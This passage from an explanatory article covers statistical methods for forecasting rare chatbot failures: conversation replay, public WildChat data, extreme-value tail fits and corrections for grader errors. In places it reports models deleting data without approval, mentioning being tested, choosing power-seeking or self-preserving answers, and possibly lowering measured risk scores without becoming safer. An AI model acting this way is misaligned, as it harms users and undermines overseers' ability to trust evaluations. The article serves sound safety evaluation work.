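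OpenAI used the method again in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations. The ratio between the two replays stays correct even if the replay environment changes both models' failure rates by the same factor, for example by halving them. The comparison predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content (0.07% of responses, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

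The last step of the method, checking the forecast, has been harder to keep up. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations before releasing GPT-5.5, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 card it had changed the replay software so much that it couldn't fairly compare the resulting forecasts with real use. GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only release for which it had published a check of blind forecasts. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority.

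### Replaying agents without touching real systems

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the files or websites it used may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. They had a judge model pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation. The error rate rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses,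 and read-only access to network services. The original transcript helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is also when a new kind of failure seems most likely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer judge picked the simulated transcript 42% of the time.

The replay of internal tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Astra's reasoning more often mentioned being tested than Sol's did, but excluding the tasks where either model did so barely changed the gap. OpenAI warns that the rates don't directly measure what customers will see, because the tasks came from its own staff.

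### What outside testers can do with WildChat

Outside testers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can download WildChat's public conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Predictions based on these replies had a mean error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

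With an error factor of 2.44, a measured rate of 10 failures per 100,000 responses means the real rate may be as low as 4 or as high as 24. Individual forecasts can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Such forecasts can still help distinguish common failures from rare ones, since the rates cover four orders of magnitude, but they aren't precise enough to show whether a new version is 30% worse than the last.

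WildChat's conversations are two to three years older than the real use they were meant to predict, and about two-thirds of those sampled have only one or two user messages. Even so, replaying them led GPT-5.1 to use its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use. Forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents and tools, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably explain that number, because those are six of the eight misalignment categories, whose mean error was only 3.6.

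Companies also hide most of a model's reasoning from outsiders, which makes dishonesty harder to grade. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without the reasoning, roughly tripled.

Public conversations also let testers compare models from different companies, which can't share private logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are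 high, or because Petri's averages largely reflect ordinary weaknesses, such as making things up. Newer models may also do better on both tests, which would make the rankings agree even if the tests measured different things.

An outsider can't check a WildChat forecast without the company's private failure rates. OpenAI has published this check for its own models, and WildChat came from users of OpenAI's older models, so the errors could be larger for another company's chatbot. OpenAI also ran its WildChat tests with the safety software that surrounds its models, which a tester who pays for automated access may not get. Companies could help by running the same check and publishing how far off the forecasts from public data were.

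### What the replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI replayed only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), business accounts, automated access and conversations with attached files. This would leave out someone who asks about antidepressants in a Temporary Chat to keep the question private, or who attaches a photo of a pill packet. The check after release excluded the same traffic, so a forecast could closely match its results and still be wrong about these users.

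Privacy limits which conversations can be replayed and who can check the results. OpenAI publishes only overall rates, so outsiders can't read the conversations behind them or judge whether the grader was right.

The users in a replay also can't react to the new model, which writes only one reply. Every earlier reply comes from the old model. Suppose the new model would encourage a patient's doubts a little more in each message until they stopped taking their tablets. In a replay, its one reply would follow those of a more careful model, and the patient would never see it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Simulating several turns might still improve forecasts of failures that build up slowly, even if it doesn't help on average across their 20 categories.

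### Why OpenAI still uses targeted tests

A random sample of conversations provides little evidence of how a model would respond to someone who is planning violence or in a severe crisis. Developers need to know this even if such conversations are very rare, because one bad reply could lead to a death. OpenAI says replay complements targeted tests and red teaming but can't replace them. It still tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult prompts and warned that the error rates from those tests don't represent ordinary use.

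A team testing medical advice could use both methods. It could replay real conversations to estimate how often the chatbot encourages users to stop taking a medicine. It could also test the model on a targeted set of hundreds of messages about insulin, epilepsy drugs and blood thinners, where a single wrong answer is most dangerous. The team could then fix the cases the model handles badly without waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

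OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a replay of a million. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a failure that affects one message in 10 million would happen about 260 times a day.

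## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the team runs its 4,800 medicine prompts on a new model and finds no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that the test missed it by luck. If the model fails on a share q of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The team can reject any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it can't reject satisfies

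(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − q) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, log(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

q ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test of 4,800 independent prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,600. This means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,600, a test of this size would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

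The medicine prompts aren't independent, though. At the correlation assumed earlier, they carry about as much information as 378 independent prompts, which weakens the bound to roughly 1 in 126. The team can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every result is the same, so it has to use a pilot run on a model that sometimes fails.

Even the stronger bound, a rate of 1 in 1,600, would allow up to about 81,000 failures a day if the 4,800 prompts were a random sample of the healthcare messages that people sent ChatGPT in June 2025. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only a 4.7% chance of appearing in 4,800 representative tests (1 − 0.99999^4,800 = 0.047). To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 independent prompts without a failure.

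Finding one failure instead of none raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 1,000 for this test. But finding one is far more useful than finding none, because the team can read the failure and look for others like it.

Running more prompts can expose failures that rerunning the same prompts would miss. Suppose one model always fails on a question that one user in a million asks, and another fails once in a million tries on any question. Both have the same failure rate. A million different prompts, run once each, have a 63% chance of exposing either weakness. A thousand prompts, run a thousand times each, have the same chance of exposing the second model's weakness but only a 0.1% chance of exposing the first's.

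### Forecasting from near misses

A single pass or fail doesn't show how likely a prompt was to produce a failure. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a method that measures each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the prompt produces a failure when the model answers it once. A prompt with p = 0.001 and a prompt with p = 0.000001 will both probably pass a single trial, but the first is a thousand times as likely to fail.

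Testers can estimate the probability that a prompt causes a failure by running it many times, but a probability of one in a million would take millions of responses to estimate. When the failure is a specific harmful sentence, testers who can see the model's next-word probabilities can instead calculate the chance of that sentence without generating it.

The method then converts each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

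ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. For p = 10⁻⁶ the score is −2.63, for p = 10⁻⁴ it is −2.22, and for p = 0.5 it is 0.37.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent measurements follows one of three families of distribution. Anthropic assumes that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with centre μ and spread β, the share of values above x is

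S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Far out in the tail, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. For any tiny number ε, 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so

log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

This is a straight line. If we write its slope as a and its intercept as b, then log S = aψ + b, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S = 1/n, which gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

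Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Anthropic's paper prints log n − b in this formula, but the minus sign is apparently a typo, since the previous line in the paper implies a plus sign. A team that copied the printed version could get absurd forecasts, as the following example shows.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Here the size of the exponent fell from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

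| Number of prompts | Exponent x, where p = 10⁻ˣ | p of the worst prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |

Running each of these 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to fail about one time in 60. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would be 0.99 instead of 0.002.

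Anthropic fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test rather than to just two. Ten is still few, and errors grow the further the line is extended. If p for the worst prompt in 1,000 were 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, about a third as much, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.003 instead of 0.017, about a sixth as much.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Anthropic had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers calculated how likely four models were to give a specific harmful answer to each prompt. They used small random subsets to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger subset was to produce that answer. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

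Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer needs the right order of magnitude to know whether a failure will happen once a year or once an hour.

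For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Anthropic's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The worst prompt isn't the only thing worth forecasting. Anthropic also estimated the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once:

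1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.00001 probability of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

These experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a real model could express the same information in many ways. So in a smaller experiment, Anthropic sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword that indicated the information. The average error in forecasting the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. That is encouraging, but the experiment covered only one model and excluded substances for which any prompt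 worked in at least half of 100 responses. It also required at least a million responses, and the researchers suggest saving money by dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

Anthropic also used prompts that weren't hostile. It generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, each giving a model a job and a personality, and forecast which would lead the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The line was more accurate than the bell curve on single questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the worst probability compared with 0.12, but the two were about equally accurate on averages over several questions. As with the 2022 questions, these answers may not match what a model does when it has a real choice.

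In all of these experiments, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover changes in what people ask. The deployment set was at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. Anthropic expects the line to extend to billions of prompts, but nobody can check that directly before a release.

### Why the line usually overshoots

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mathematically derives the sources of the forecast's errors, one of which affects every model. To draw the line, a team has to decide how rare its highest-scoring prompt is, and the method treats the highest of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 prompt. The true rarity varies from sample to sample, and on a logarithmic scale it is greater on average than the method assumes. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the next-highest scores. The method therefore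 places the top scores too close together on that scale, and the fitted score climbs too fast as prompts get rarer.

The bias is moderate. If the tail really is straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment about 4.6 times larger than the actual one. In the worked example, the team would forecast roughly 0.04 for the worst of 100,000 prompts instead of 0.017. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that about two-thirds of its forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum give corrections that remove the bias on average, but the random error remains.

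A curved tail adds a further error. The line will overshoot if the scores level off because they are approaching a maximum, and undershoot if they rise faster than a line as prompts get rarer.

### Failure types missing from the test

Some failures come from a separate kind of message whose risks are unrelated to those of ordinary messages, such as the one from the trekker with diabetes who plans to leave behind anything that needs a fridge. Suppose one medicine conversation in 10,000 is of this kind, and the chatbot fails on half of them. A test of 1,000 representative conversations has a 90% chance of containing none (0.9999^1,000 = 0.90). In 100,000 real conversations, about ten would be of this kind, and the chatbot would fail on about five.

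If the test contains no prompts of the rare type, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line is fitted to those scores. The team would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails 1.7% of the time, when about ten of those prompts fail 50% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the rare type's highest score exceeds that of the ordinary messages, the gap is subtracted from the forecast error, so a method that usually predicts too much risk can predict far too little.

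They also found underestimates with real prompts. They took 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

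Those factors overstate the usual error, because the researchers picked the worst size for each model and 44 prompts is a very small test. A hidden type of prompt may not fully explain the low forecasts, since a curved tail can also cause them. In a related analysis of one small model, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 and 25,000 were too high. More real prompts can therefore remove the underestimate, at least for this kind of failure.

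Generating more prompts may not reveal a rare failure. The chance that a test misses a type of prompt altogether is (1 − g)ᵐ, where m is the number of prompts and g is how often the generator writes that type. This chance doesn't depend on how often real users write that type.

| How often the generator writes the type | Chance that 1,000 prompts include none | 30,000 prompts | 3,000,000 prompts |
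| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 5% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When g is zero, (1 − g)ᵐ equals 1 for every m. The 3/n bound keeps shrinking as the team adds prompts, but it only covers failures among the messages this generator writes. After three million prompts without a failure, the team could correctly report a rate below one in a million for that generator and still not know how often the model fails on messages from people packing for treks.

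A different forecasting formula wouldn't help, because the scores it uses contain no information about the missing type. Checking that the generated prompts resemble real ones on average wouldn't help either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount in how risky their riskiest prompts are. Their proof adds a dangerous type that determines the worst case but is too rare to affect an average, making up only two prompts in every N, where N is the size of the deployment.

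Their own proposal is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and train the model until its results on the test predict its results in the deployment. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret and the researchers had deliberately made one effective kind of attack rare. On the toxic WildChat prompts, their first attempts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

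This training needs large sets of prompts that include the rare types, and the researchers tested it only on new prompts of the kinds used in training. It therefore seems most useful to a team that already knows its rare types and wants to make repeated forecasts from small tests. A model could also learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for instance by giving away the password later in its reply. The researchers checked longer replies for this and found no leaks.

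Once someone has noticed a type of prompt, a team can estimate how much it adds to the overall failure rate without waiting for such prompts to turn up at random. The team writes 1,000 prompts of that type, measures the failure rate, and multiplies it by the type's share of real conversations. If the chatbot fails on 20% of the trekking messages and they make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, those messages add 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. The targeted test measures the 20% quite precisely, but the share has to come from logs or other usage records. If the share is uncertain by a factor of five, the estimate is too.

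### When most of the reported failures are false

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. If it detects only a share d of failures, a test with no flagged responses gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 ÷ (d × n), rather than 3/n. For 4,800 independent prompts, a grader that catches half of the failures raises the bound from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 800.

False alarms distort the estimated failure rate much more when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 10 are real failures. The grader detects 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, error rates that most teams would consider good. On average, it flags 9.5 of the real failures and about 500 of the 99,990 harmless responses. Fewer than 2% of these roughly 509 flags are real, and the team reports a failure rate of 0.51% when the true rate is 0.01%.

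False alarms can also ruin a forecast based on near misses. With this grader, a prompt whose real p is one in a million appears to have a p of about 0.005, and so does every other harmless prompt. The ten highest scores would then mostly reflect random grading errors. Anthropic avoided the problem by calculating the probability of exact words or searching for keywords. Those methods work for a specific fact, but there are thousands of ways a chatbot can encourage someone to stop taking their tablets.

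If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total. Let θ be the true failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Flags come from detected failures and from false alarms, so

flagged share = θ × d + (1 − θ) × f

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)

In the example, (0.00509 − 0.005) ÷ (0.95 − 0.005) is about 0.0001, or 10 failures per 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

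The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. The next table shows the corrected estimate from the same 509 flags if the team is slightly wrong about that rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failures per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.40% | 115 |
| 0.45% | 62 |
| 0.50% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.55% | −43 |
| 0.60% | −96 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate turns an estimate of 10 failures into 115, or into a negative number. The detection rate matters much less. If the team believed it was 85% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise from 10 to 11. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, for a method that fixes both rates in advance. If θ is the true failure rate, small errors in the detection rate and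 the false-alarm rate affect the method's estimate in the ratio θ to 1 − θ. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate therefore matters about 10,000 times as much.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

Teams measure a grader's error rates by having people label some of the same responses. For rare failures, this takes far more than the 40 conversations used to check Bloom's grader. By the 3/n rule, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% would require people to label 30,000 harmless responses and the grader to get every one right.

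Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate how much uncertainty the human labels leave. Their formulas concern correct answers, but the same algebra works for failures. If people have labelled m₀ harmless responses and m₁ failures, and s is the flagged share of n test responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² d(1 − d)/m₁] ÷ (d − f)²

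The terms in the square brackets come, in order, from chance variation in the number of flags, uncertainty about false alarms, and uncertainty about detection. In the medicine example, if people have labelled 10,000 harmless responses and 100 failures, the estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 has a margin of error of about 150. Uncertainty about false alarms accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. Even if the team knew the false-alarm rate exactly, the margin would still be about 47, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from one set of 100,000 responses to the next.

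The correction works much better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that judged 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones correctly, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the grader made no errors, almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, whatever the true rate was.

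They also asked when a corrected grader is better than estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of seven grader models. On an easier benchmark, one grader did better than human labels alone. By their formula, the medicine grader, with its 95% detection rate and 0.5% false alarm rate, would be worth using this way only if the model failed on more than about 0.6% of responses.

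The labelled set used for the correction doesn't need the same share of failures as the test, so a team can add extra failures from red teaming to measure detection. But the correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both sets, which is easy to get wrong. If people label mostly clear-cut responses, the false-alarm rate might come out at 0.3% when it is 0.5% on the messier test responses. The corrected estimate would then be 221 failures per 100,000 instead of 10.

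*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close. For a grader that flags 60% of failures and 40% of harmless responses, the formula divides by 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of five points in the result. The paper also considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

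estimate = failure rate in the labelled set + λ × (flagged share in the test − flagged share in the labelled set)

The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the grader at all, and the best λ is higher when the grader is better. This method avoids dividing by a small number, but it needs failures in the labelled set. If failures occur in 1 in 10,000 responses, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the team then can't tell how useful the grader's flags are.

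Shen and colleagues' method estimates the failure rate together with both of the grader's error rates, which it restricts to a range that the human labels make plausible. When they used it to estimate how often a small open model gave unsafe answers, the squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by the grader's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The restriction introduces a small bias if the range is wrong, and with enough labels an unrestricted method can do better. A 30% reduction in squared error is equivalent to having roughly 40% more human labels, which helps with ordinary failures but is far too little to make the estimate of 10 failures with a margin of 150 usable.

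For a failure this rare, people would do better to read all 509 flagged responses. That is much less work than labelling 10,000 harmless ones, and it would remove nearly all the false alarms. They should find 9 or 10 real failures. If they found 10, the range from chance variation alone would be about 5 to 18 detectable failures per 100,000 responses, far narrower than the range the correction gives. A second grader could reduce the number of responses people need to read. If its false alarms were independent of the first one's, both would flag only two or three harmless responses in 100,000, but two language models will probably wrongly flag some of the same responses.

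Reading the flagged responses doesn't show what the grader missed, and the o3-mini test left the same gap. In the medicine example, if people read 1,000 of the 99,491 unflagged responses and found no failures, the 3/n rule would still allow about 300 among the rest. The team can instead rely on the 95% detection rate and conclude that the grader missed one failure at most. But that rate comes from failures people had already recognised, and the grader may do much worse on other kinds, such as a reply that helps someone pack for a trek without their insulin.
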